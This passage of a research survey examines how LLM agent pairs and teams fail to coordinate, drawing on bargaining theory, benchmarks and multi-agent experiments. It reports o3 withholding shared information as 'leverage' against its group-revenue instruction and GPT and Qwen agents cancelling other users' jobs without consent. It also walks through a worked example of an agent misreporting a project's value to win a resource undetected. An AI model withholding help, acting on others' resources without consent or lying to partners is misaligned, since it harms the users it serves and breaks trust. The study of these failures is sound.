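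A conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how agents can take three of the steps and still fail. They had to find a route through a 7×7 street map from the top left corner, (0,0), to the bottom right, (6,6). Only the second agent could see the walls. In its first message it listed eight of them, but it had swapped rows and columns. Six of the walls ended up in the wrong place:

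| Position in the list | Actual position |
|---|---|
| (1,3) | (3,1) |
| (4,2) | (2,4) |
| (5,2) | (2,5) |
| (6,3) | (3,6) |
| (6,4) | (4,6) |
| (0,6) | (6,0) |

The other two walls, at (1,1) and (3,3), were correct because swapping equal coordinates changes nothing. The start and the goal also have equal coordinates, so the agents could agree on both without noticing the swap. The first agent corrected some coordinates in its reply but did not question the walls, which it could not see.

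The agents asked a question, wrote out a combined map and checked the route against it step by step, but the map was wrong. Sun and colleagues call the wall list fabricated, although it would have been accurate if both agents had put the column first. The second agent had all the facts about the walls and sent them. The pair failed because the agents had not established which number stood for the row, and asking would have exposed the problem.

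To test the automated judge, Sun and colleagues had four experts label 100 conversations, half of them failures. The table gives two versions of kappa, which measure how well the experts agreed with one another and how well the judge agreed with their majority verdict.

| Step | Among the experts | Judge and expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded claims | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Questions to the partner | 0.65 | 0.67 |
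| Combined statement | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Recomputation | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The labels are good enough to show broad patterns. But the experts agreed least about grounded claims, which Sun and colleagues consider the clearest sign separating failure from success. In a long chain of deductions, it can be hard to tell whether an agent made something up or just drew a wrong conclusion.

A missing step may not be the cause of a failure. A pair that misunderstands the puzzle from the start may skip the final check, but would have failed even with it. Also, 13% of the failed conversations contained all four steps. Prompts that require the steps recover part of the loss, which is better evidence that missing steps cause some failures.

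### Whether more turns help

If agents need to ask, answer and confirm, having more turns should help. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with five games in which each player has private information that is hard to put into a short text, such as a photograph or a chess position. Each player could send 128 tokens in total, divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Players could split one long message into pieces and do just as well, so their scores should never fall as the number of turns rises. The scores should improve if players use the extra turns to ask questions.

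For most models and games, scores stayed flat or fell with more turns. On questions about a pair of images, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on fell from 61.5% correct with two turns to 58.8% with sixteen. Without reasoning, it improved from 53.2% to 59.3%, so conversation may partly substitute for private reasoning. Newer Gemini models showed similar trends.

Scores fell most clearly in two games where one player describes an image and the other picks it out of a set. The players stopped too soon. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen turns on average when choosing between photographs, although the prompt told it to ask if it was unsure. The players wrote shorter messages and sent hardly any more of them, so they exchanged less information than before.

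Extra turns helped a lot in only one game, in which two players look for the one person who appears in both of their lists. The models mostly guessed names until one matched. With sixteen turns, a program that proposed a random person each turn did better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

Eisenstein and colleagues also considered whether the players were too quick to agree. They found little sign of this in the chess game, where the players work out which of two positions came first. When one Gemini player suggested an answer before the end and the other accepted it, the answer was right 90% or 95% of the time, depending on the model, which is better than either model's overall accuracy.

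Li and colleagues also varied the length of discussion, using GPT-4.1 on three of their tasks. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then dropped to 13.3% after twenty. The samples are too small to show that the last five rounds lowered accuracy. Even the best result was far below the 73.3% that a single agent achieved with all the facts.

People seem to get more out of a short exchange than the models do. In an earlier study with the same photographs, human pairs picked the right one 86% to 91% of the time, more often than any of the models did, and used only about 60 words per image between them. They also had to choose from a larger set. But they spoke aloud, could take as many turns as they liked within a five-minute session, and knew that one of the images always matched.

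## When the agents' interests conflict

Sharing the facts did not eliminate the gap in the Stanford game, but the agents may have had good reason to miss the optimum. Yao and colleagues tell each agent to maximise its own reward, so an agent in gen_012 that rejects the 2 points it would get under the optimum and holds out for 9 or 18 is following its instructions.

Most scenarios have several joint optima, so this objection applies to fewer of them than one might expect. The table, calculated from the published projects, gives the most even joint optimum in each of the four scenarios with the sharpest conflict.

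| Scenario | Highest total | Most even way to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| gen_053 | 12 | (6, 6) |
| gen_104 | 21 | (11, 10) |
| gen_062 | 19 | (12, 7) |
| gen_012 | 29 | (27, 2) or (2, 27) |

In gen_053, each agent can run its best project once. In gen_104, both agents can turn wood into points at the same rate, so the total hardly depends on who gets the wood. The agents still compete in both scenarios, since each would like a larger share, but the pair can reach the optimum without either agent accepting a bad deal.

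When the projects stay the same and the best allocation gives one agent more points, the agents can also take turns being the higher earner. If it is the partner's turn to take the stone in gen_012, an agent that takes it anyway only voids the round and loses its own 2 points. So an agent that expects its partner to keep to the rotation does best by keeping to it too, even in the last round. But the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and the share that kept alternating over four rounds was 2.2%. These figures include scenarios in which the agents had no need to take turns.

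### Why talk loses credibility as interests diverge

Farrell and Rabin's worker, Sally, could still convey a rough idea of her ability if she wanted to exaggerate only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how rough that idea would be. In their model, a sender who knows a number sends a message to a receiver who does not know it, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects both. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in.

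A standard example shows why. Let $m$ be the amount of a resource that the sender needs, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The receiver chooses how much to leave, $y$, and wants $y = m$. The sender wants slightly more, $y = m + b$. Each agent's loss is the square of the distance between $y$ and its preferred amount. Exact reports cannot work, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would always add $b$ to $m$.

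Suppose instead that the sender says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at $x$. The receiver responds with the middle of the interval, which is $x/2$ after "low" and $(1+x)/2$ after "high". A sender whose need is exactly $x$ must find both responses equally good, so its preferred amount has to lie halfway between them:

$$x + b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac{1+x}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which gives } x = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

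If $b$ is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. Senders who need less than that say "low" and get 0.15, and the rest say "high" and get 0.65. No sender would do better by using the other word. With a smaller conflict, the sender can credibly use more categories, three if $b$ is 0.05 and seven if it is 0.01. Once $b$ reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and the receiver learns nothing.

The Stanford game is more complicated, since both agents send messages and both act, but it offers similar temptations. Suppose the second agent in gen_012 will accept whatever plan gives the highest total. With honest reports, (27, 2) and (2, 27) tie at 29. If the first agent claims that its stone project is worth 10 points instead of 9, the total appears to be 32 when it takes the stone and 29 when its partner does. The first agent then gets the stone and earns 27 instead of 2. The lie goes undetected because its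 partner never learns what it earned.

At a compatibility ratio of 1.0, an agent gains nothing from such a lie, because it can already earn its solo maximum by being honest. In theory, then, agents have a reason to distrust messages at a ratio of 0.5 but not at 1.0, where their interests fit together.

### When honest trade is impossible

A theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite goes further, because it covers any rules the two sides might adopt. A seller owns an item that a buyer may want, and each knows only what the item is worth to itself. The two values are independent and come from known, continuous ranges that overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Each side wants to maximise its own expected gain and can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee that they trade exactly when the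 buyer values the item more than the seller does.

An example shows where the difficulty comes from. The item is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely.

| | Worth 20 to the buyer | Worth 100 to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the seller 0 | Trade at 20 or less | Trade at some price $p$ |
| Costs the seller 80 | No trade | Trade at 80 or more |

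A buyer who values the item at 100 and says so pays $p$ half the time and at least 80 the other half, so it gains at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(100-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(20)$ on average. If it pretends to value the item at 20, it trades only with the low-cost seller, but it pays 20 or less and so gains at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(80)$ on average. Honesty is therefore worthwhile only if $p$ is at most 40.

The low-cost seller faces the same choice in reverse. If it is honest, it receives $p$ half the time and at most 20 the other half. If it claims a cost of 80, it sells half the time, for at least 80, so it will be honest only if $p$ is at least 60. No price satisfies both conditions. An outsider could solve the problem by charging the buyer 40 and paying the seller 60, which would cost the outsider an average of 5 per meeting. Without that subsidy, a fixed price of 20 removes any reason to lie but rules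 out trade with the high-cost seller. The pair then gains an average of 30 points out of a possible 35.

With only two values per side, other numbers can make honest trade possible. The theorem proves that this cannot happen with continuous, overlapping ranges.

The Stanford game meets some of these assumptions. Each agent has private information, the prompt tells it to pursue its own reward, and no outsider adds money. But the theorem allows payments, whereas the agents in the game cannot compensate each other, which makes agreement harder. The game also differs in that neither agent owns the pool, and an agent that walks away from a deal can still void the round. The agents do not know how likely different projects are, and their two lists are not independent because the generator designs them together. The theorem therefore cannot prove that pairs in this game must fall short, and it does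 not apply to the transparent games, where little or nothing is private.

The prompt affects whether language models pursue their own reward as single-mindedly as the theory assumes. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, a study unrelated to the Stanford one, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In one version, two agents each value the whole resource at 2, receive shares in proportion to their bids and pay what they bid. Selfish play leads both to bid 0.5 and earn 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. Agents prompted to think only of the current round settled on the selfish bids. With ten rounds and a hint that lower bids would help everyone, they came close to the highest combined earnings, although their goal was still their own reward. The hint also included instructions to signal cooperation and punish exploitation,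 which nearly gave away the answer.

### What a rational bargainer would lose

A theoretical solution can show how much joint reward agents should lose to conflicting interests and private information. Liang and Xu (2026) use one in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* to judge models that bargain over a supply contract. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The quantity and the delay in reaching agreement determine the total profit, and the payment only divides it.

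A buyer that expects high demand has a reason to act as if it expects low demand, so that it pays less. In the theoretical solution, waiting can show the seller which type of buyer it faces. When the seller makes the first offer, the high-demand buyer accepts it at once, while the low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer in the second round. Waiting lowers an agent's profit because each extra round multiplies that profit by a discount factor, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 in the experiment.

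Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with copies of themselves, in 2,160 negotiations altogether. The table shows the share of the maximum surplus they achieved, before and after deducting losses from delay.

| | Rounds | Before delay | After delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
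| All models | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Theoretical solution | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Rational bargainers would lose 3.6% of the surplus in this setting, while the models lost 33.8%. The stronger models chose better contracts but took longer to agree on them, which cancelled out their advantage. Self-interest cannot explain why the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, even though both agents were prompted to refuse such offers.

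The delay figures need some caution because a round between two models takes seconds. Liang and Xu therefore describe the discounted result as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses. Without discounting, the models lost less than 5%. The theoretical solution also assumes that both sides follow it, so an agent facing an unpredictable partner may have good reason to take more rounds.

The buyer's share of the surplus in self-play did vary, averaging 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A payment can shift surplus between buyer and seller without reducing the total, but the Stanford game has no equivalent way to do this.

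Telling a rational refusal from a poor decision requires knowing what the other side wanted. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models haggle over a price with a simulated partner whose hidden limit, urgency and attitude the researchers knew. They compared an agent that had to infer these traits with one given the correct probabilities and one given the traits themselves. If the agent given the traits still falls short of a computed best strategy, the shortfall comes from acting badly on known facts. Of the 13 agents tested, the strongest closed nearly every feasible deal but won quite different amounts. However, the method measures only one side's gain, which in price haggling comes at the other side's expense.

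### One agent for each user or one for everyone

Conflict matters most in practice when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve all users. Its four environments are a computing budget shared by researchers, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic that has to fit in urgent patients, and group orders and bookings made by personal assistants. The teams are larger than a pair, with 4 to 16 agents in the computing task and 17 to 52 in the clinic.

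The table gives results for Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The team members could message one another.

| Environment | Model | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Merge queue | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

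In the fourth environment, one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did.

These gaps combine the effects of divided loyalties and divided information, since the coordinator has every request in one context. Much of what went wrong in the teams did not come from competing interests. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents did cancel or shrink other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Opus 5 never interfered and still scored less than half as much in a team as it did as a coordinator.

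In the personal assistant tasks, the agent that placed the order often did so before reading the request. The request had been sent to that agent in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but was in its context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the request survived in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the rule. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. The rule did not change whose interests each agent served, so conflicting interests cannot be the main reason for those failures.

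The clinic results are similar. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move someone else's routine appointment, so the patients' interests do conflict. But when the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3%, well above that of the coordinator without these instructions. Before that, having a messaging tool had lowered the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 81.0% to 69.5% on the runs that teams with and without the tool both completed, although teams without it could still read shared patient notes.

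Competing priorities probably matter more in the other two environments. Merge-queue teams did better than the coordinator once they knew the release manager's order of priority and the lead cut the last item. The computing teams improved with a leader whose only aim was the highest total value. With both this leader and the instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Both remedies give the agents a common standard for deciding who should yield, so they may work by settling the conflict, organising the work or both.

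### When everyone shares the reward

If conflict caused the whole gap, the gap should disappear when the agents share one reward. Wang and colleagues test this directly with their menu and job-allocation tasks, in which the agents do share one. They compare a single agent that has all the information and makes one decision with groups whose members each have part of the information and must discuss it.

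Their software has each agent estimate the facts from its own view and the conversation, propose a decision, and then either accept the current proposal or write a message explaining its objection. A discussion lasts up to six rounds. Each of the seven models attempted 60 problems per task with its built-in reasoning switched off. These are the scores for the menu task without outside tools, as a percentage of the maximum, first for two agents in discussion and then for one agent alone.

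| Model | Tastes given as numbers | Tastes described in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 34.6 / 90.0 | 38.3 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.6 / 91.5 | 30.1 / 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 / 10.9 | 9.8 / 18.1 |

When agents discussed the numerical version in pairs, GPT-5.1 scored almost as high as it did alone, while GPT-4.1-mini scored more than 80 points lower. Most of that drop came from menus that couldn't be made with the available ingredients. Only 13% of GPT-4.1-mini's menus were feasible, but those averaged about 91% of the maximum. The agents shared a goal and could choose good dishes, but they lost track of the available ingredients. With verbal descriptions, even GPT-5.1 scored 35 points lower in pairs than alone.

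The job-allocation task, in which a leader and two workers divide up ten jobs, produced less consistent results. For four models, the researchers added a third condition in which every member had all the facts but the group still held a discussion.

| Model | Alone, all facts | Group, divided facts | Group, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 |
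| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini scored higher in a group than alone even with divided facts. Both differences are at most about one and a half standard errors, so chance could account for them. But the difference was larger when GPT-4.1-mini could use a calculator and a solver. It then scored 68.0 in a group and 44.8 alone. Wang and colleagues concluded from individual cases that discussion lets agents notice and correct mistakes. The third condition supports this, since all four models did better in a group with all the facts than alone. However, the lone agent had only one attempt, and reviewing its own answer might have helped it just as much.

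Dividing the facts lowered these groups' scores by between 5 and 34 points, even though their members had no conflict of interest. A leader made the final decision, so members couldn't cause an overdraw by acting separately either.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Some models behave as if their interests conflicted even when prompted to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a game where agents lose nothing by helping each other. The game spreads 100 pieces of information among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and a public directory lists which agent has each piece. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like, and the sender keeps a copy of what it sends. Only the agent that submits a task earns revenue for it, but every agent is prompted to maximise the whole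 group's revenue.

The best strategy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit tasks as soon as possible. A program that does this completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why models complete fewer, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, an agent mainly has to answer them, so a shortfall should show that it is unwilling to help. When software answers all the requests, the agent still has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, so a shortfall should show that it is unable to do this well. The table gives the completed tasks as a share of the program's total.

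| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

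OpenAI's o3 played almost perfectly when others were certain to help it, but completed few tasks when it had to help them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered requests well but was poor at making them.

The private reasoning of o3 supports the first diagnosis. In 39.3% of its entries, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 never did. In one entry, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules contain no trading. An agent that cared only about its own revenue might still withhold information in the hope of getting something in return, so the behaviour may be less pointless for the individual than the paper suggests. But it goes against the instruction to maximise the group's revenue.

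A low score with automatic requests does not always mean that a model refuses to help. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests, yet its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the software took over the asking. The software sends a request to every agent that holds a missing piece, which produces many more messages than o3-mini would send. The model may have handled the extra messages badly, or it may have behaved differently when its own requests were no longer part of an exchange.

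Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies: spelling out the best strategy in the prompt, paying the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared, and hiding the other agents' revenues, public messages and the agent's own earlier reasoning. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to about 49% of the maximum, while the explicit strategy raised it to only about 31%. This suggests that o3 was held back more by a lack of incentive than by not knowing the strategy. GPT-5-mini had appeared just as uncooperative in the automated games, but the explicit strategy helped it more than the bonus did, doubling its output to about 77%. Hiding information more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only to 12%, and reduced Sonnet 4's by 15%.

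### How much of the gap conflict can explain

Pairs in the Stanford game do worse as the compatibility ratio falls, which gives a rough limit on how much conflict contributes. The table shows results averaged over all six pairings.

| Ratio | Rounds that missed the optimum | Joint reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 11% |
| Average | 48% | 22% |

If pairs did as well at every ratio as they do at 1.0, they would miss the optimum in 29% of rounds instead of 48% and lose 11% of the reward instead of 22%. By this estimate, conflict accounts for about two-fifths of the missed optima and half of the lost reward.

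These shares are probably too high. When two agents need the same resource, a small mistake is more likely to cause an overdraw, even if both are willing to compromise. The lower ratios therefore increase both the conflict and the difficulty of the task.

A pair that refuses a lopsided optimum also loses very little reward, at most 7% of the maximum in gen_012 and gen_062 if the agents settle on the best alternative. At a ratio of 0.5, overdraws account for about three-quarters of the lost reward. Self-interest can explain an overdraw only as a failed gamble, for instance when each agent holds out for the larger share and expects the other to give way. The automated judge found threatening language in only 2.4% of rounds.

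Some of the loss at a ratio of 1.0 could still come from conflict that the agents imagine. They do not know at the start whether their interests clash, and the sample response in their prompt suggests bluffing. In the zero-cost game, o3 bargained even though there was nothing to bargain over. Running the same scenarios with both agents instructed to maximise their combined total would help separate real and imagined conflict from the other causes.

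## How pairs settle on a plan

Two agents can want the same thing, know the same facts and still fail, because there may be several good plans and they have to choose the same one. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots that need to recharge at the same time. There are two charging bays with room for one robot each, and each robot has to pick a bay without knowing which one the other will pick. If success counts as 1 for each robot and failure as 0, these are the outcomes:

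| | Second robot goes left | Second robot goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot goes left | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| First robot goes right | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both successful outcomes are equilibria, since neither robot could gain by changing only its own choice. They are also equally good, so aiming for the best outcome doesn't determine where each robot should go. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

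Settling on a plan is hardest for two identical robots that need to take different bays. Because they run the same program from the same starting point, they always drive to the same one. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains that identical agents cannot reach the best payoff in such a game without some randomness. If the robots can exchange one message, each can send a random number, and the one with the larger number goes left. With ten-bit numbers, they tie once in 1,024 tries on average.

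### Focal points

People often solve such problems without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling reported in 1960 that he had asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged neither. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Each person could expect the other to think of the station, although it has no special advantage as a meeting place. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, which *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff.

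A focal point helps two agents that have to make the same choice, but it can hurt two that have to choose differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model that could not communicate but knew they were copies. In most types of two-player game, they did better than the standard game-theoretic equilibrium, especially when they had to match. Among models with downloadable weights, the result reversed in games where the players had to choose differently and in the "battle of the sexes", where both players want to match but each prefers a different option. Models in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) that could not communicate matched in 47% of battle-of-the-sexes games, slightly less often than two tossed coins would.

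The Stanford scenario gen_017, described earlier, has a similar problem. Each agent's best plan needs nearly all the stone, but there is enough gold for both to fall back on.

| | Second agent takes stone | Second agent takes gold |
|---|---|---|
| First agent takes stone | overdraw (0, 0) | (9, 6) |
| First agent takes gold | (6, 9) | (6, 6) |

The pair can earn 15 in two ways, and seeing both project lists does not tell the agents which way to choose. Suppose they cannot talk and each takes the stone with probability $p$. Their expected total is

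$$15 \times 2p(1-p) + 12(1-p)^2 = 12 + 6p - 18p^2,$$

which is never more than 12.5, or 83% of the maximum. Talking can remove this loss, since one agent only has to offer the stone to the other.

### Opposite ideas of what is natural

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, study agents that have to work with a partner they have never met. In their Cat and Dog game, a player called Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Her partner, Bob, is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, and Bob can see the light. Both players receive the same reward:

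| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Alice ends the game at once | 1 |
| Alice pays 5 to remove the wall, and Bob names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Alice relies on the light, and Bob guesses correctly | 10 |
| Alice relies on the light, and Bob guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Alice relies on the light, and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |

The light is useful only if both players agree on what it means. If Bob always guesses, and interprets the light as Alice does with probability $q$, relying on it earns $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$ on average. That is better than the safe 5 only if $q$ is above 0.75. Two strangers have no reason to be that confident, so Alice should remove the wall.

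In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but chose the light to mean cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 decided that the light naturally meant dog, because a light is a kind of warning, and did not consider declining to guess. The prompts had told the agents that they would be scored with independently built partners and asked them to do well in those pairings.

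Gemini 3 Pro used its convention consistently, so it did well with copies of itself. Other models did poorly even with their own copies. In 100 games between copies, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, both below the safe score of 5. Grok turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and usually turned the light on for both animals.

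The researchers also had models write programs for both roles and combined one model's Alice with another's Bob. Some programs matched the alphabetically first animal, the cat, with "on". Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so they matched the cat with "off". Alphabetical order is also unreliable because it depends on the language; in German, the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). In another game, two players had to pick the same lever. One lever had the highest reward, 1.01, and a different one was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the higher reward, so the two models' choices did not match even though each was sensible.

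More reasoning has a mixed effect. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that it became more likely to imagine a convention that its partner shared. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores differ by less than chance could explain. Newer models became more cautious with more effort, as the share of games in which they removed the wall shows:

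| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing as Alice, scored 5 in all twenty of its games, which suggests that it removed the wall every time, unlike its predecessor. But removing the wall is the best choice only when the partner's conventions are unknown. Two copies of a model that reliably read the light the same way would score twice as much by using the light.

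Agents do much better when they can learn from experience. In a ten-round version, where playing safe throughout earns 50 and the maximum is 100, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. The Stanford agents have an even easier task because they can propose a convention in words. Cat and Dog shows how poorly models guess each other's choices, but pairs that can talk have less need to guess. Hayler and colleagues' remedy is to give both agents a written principle against arbitrary conventions.

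### Why agents that act at once can block each other

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each holds one fork and nobody can eat.

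In the benchmark, five copies of a model play for up to 30 steps. At each step, an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right one, release what it holds or wait. The agents know the goal but cannot send messages. A run counts as a deadlock if all the forks are in use and no agent has two, or if time runs out before every agent has eaten enough. Each figure in the table is the share of 20 or 30 runs that ended in deadlock.

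| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

Agents that chose at random deadlocked least, because they rarely all did the same thing. Only GPT-5.2 had a deadlock rate close enough to theirs that chance could explain the difference. Having agents act one at a time solved the problem for three models, since each agent could see which forks were already taken. Copies of Opus 4.5 still failed in most runs because they used more than a third of their actions to wait and ran out of time.

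Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most. One round of messages before each step hardly helped, and 87% of runs still deadlocked. With three rounds, none did, and with five, 5% did. When all agents send their first message at once, they can all announce the same plan, and they need another round to notice and resolve the clash. Letting the agents see past steps made no detectable difference. Telling agents in odd and even seats to reach for different forks first also eliminated deadlocks, as did telling agents to wait a random time before grabbing a fork. With ten philosophers instead of five, only 10% of runs deadlocked, because a coincidence that blocks the whole table is less likely.

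Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides whether agents deadlock. Under the same protocol, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% to 90% across models, and they tried most of these changes on Gemini alone. The exception was the larger table, which also cut Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 77% to 17%. A prompt that asked Gemini to think about what the others would do, without giving it a rule, cut deadlocks to 5%, so Gemini evidently could avoid the clash but did not do so unprompted.

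The Stanford agents also buy at the same time, but they send messages in turn, so one of them speaks first. That agent can propose a plan and so break the tie that traps the philosophers. The quality of the plan depends on what the agent knows at that point.

### Accepting the first proposal

Yao and colleagues found that in 12.9% of rounds, an agent proposed how much of a resource its partner should take, usually in the first message, before the agents had exchanged any facts. The partner followed about a third of these proposals exactly. Sonnet accepted 44% of proposals, Qwen 32% and GPT-5 Mini 21%. The first two columns below show the share of all these proposals that the partner followed, split by how the round ended, and the last column is calculated from them.

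| | Followed, optimum reached | Followed, optimum missed | Optimum rate when followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, fixed projects | 12.2% | 8.2% | 60% |
| All rounds, fixed projects | 16.9% | 15.5% | 52% |
| All rounds, changing projects | 14.4% | 20.9% | 41% |

When the projects change every round, accepting early proposals leads to a suboptimal outcome more often than not. Yao and colleagues state this conclusion without that condition, but with fixed projects, pairs that followed a proposal reached the optimum as often as the average pair in the study (52% of rounds). The percentages in the first row may also rest on very few cases, since 6 and 4 proposals out of 49 would produce them exactly. Showing that following a proposal makes the outcome worse would require comparing these rounds with similar ones in which the partner turned the proposal down.

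Even if following a partner's proposal was always a mistake, it could explain little of the gap. Pairs missed the optimum in 48% of all rounds, but an agent followed its partner's proposal to a suboptimal result in only about 2%.

### Repeating what worked

Once a pair has a plan that avoids an overdraw, it often keeps it. With fixed projects, pairs repeated the same purchases after 55.1% of rounds without an overdraw, but after only 0.6% of overdrawn rounds. They also repeated their purchases after 29.2% of the 339 rounds that avoided an overdraw but missed the optimum and that the pair could have improved on. This rate was 40.7% for pairs that stayed together and 15.9% when one agent had lost its memory.

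Yao and colleagues call this "stubborn anchoring". The agents do not know that they have missed the optimum, however, because each sees only its own reward and what its partner bought. Trying something new also risks an overdraw. The published results for the six pairings show what a pair stands to gain or lose by starting over:

| Ratio | Average efficiency of rounds that missed the optimum without an overdraw | Average efficiency of all rounds |
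|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 78% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 89% |

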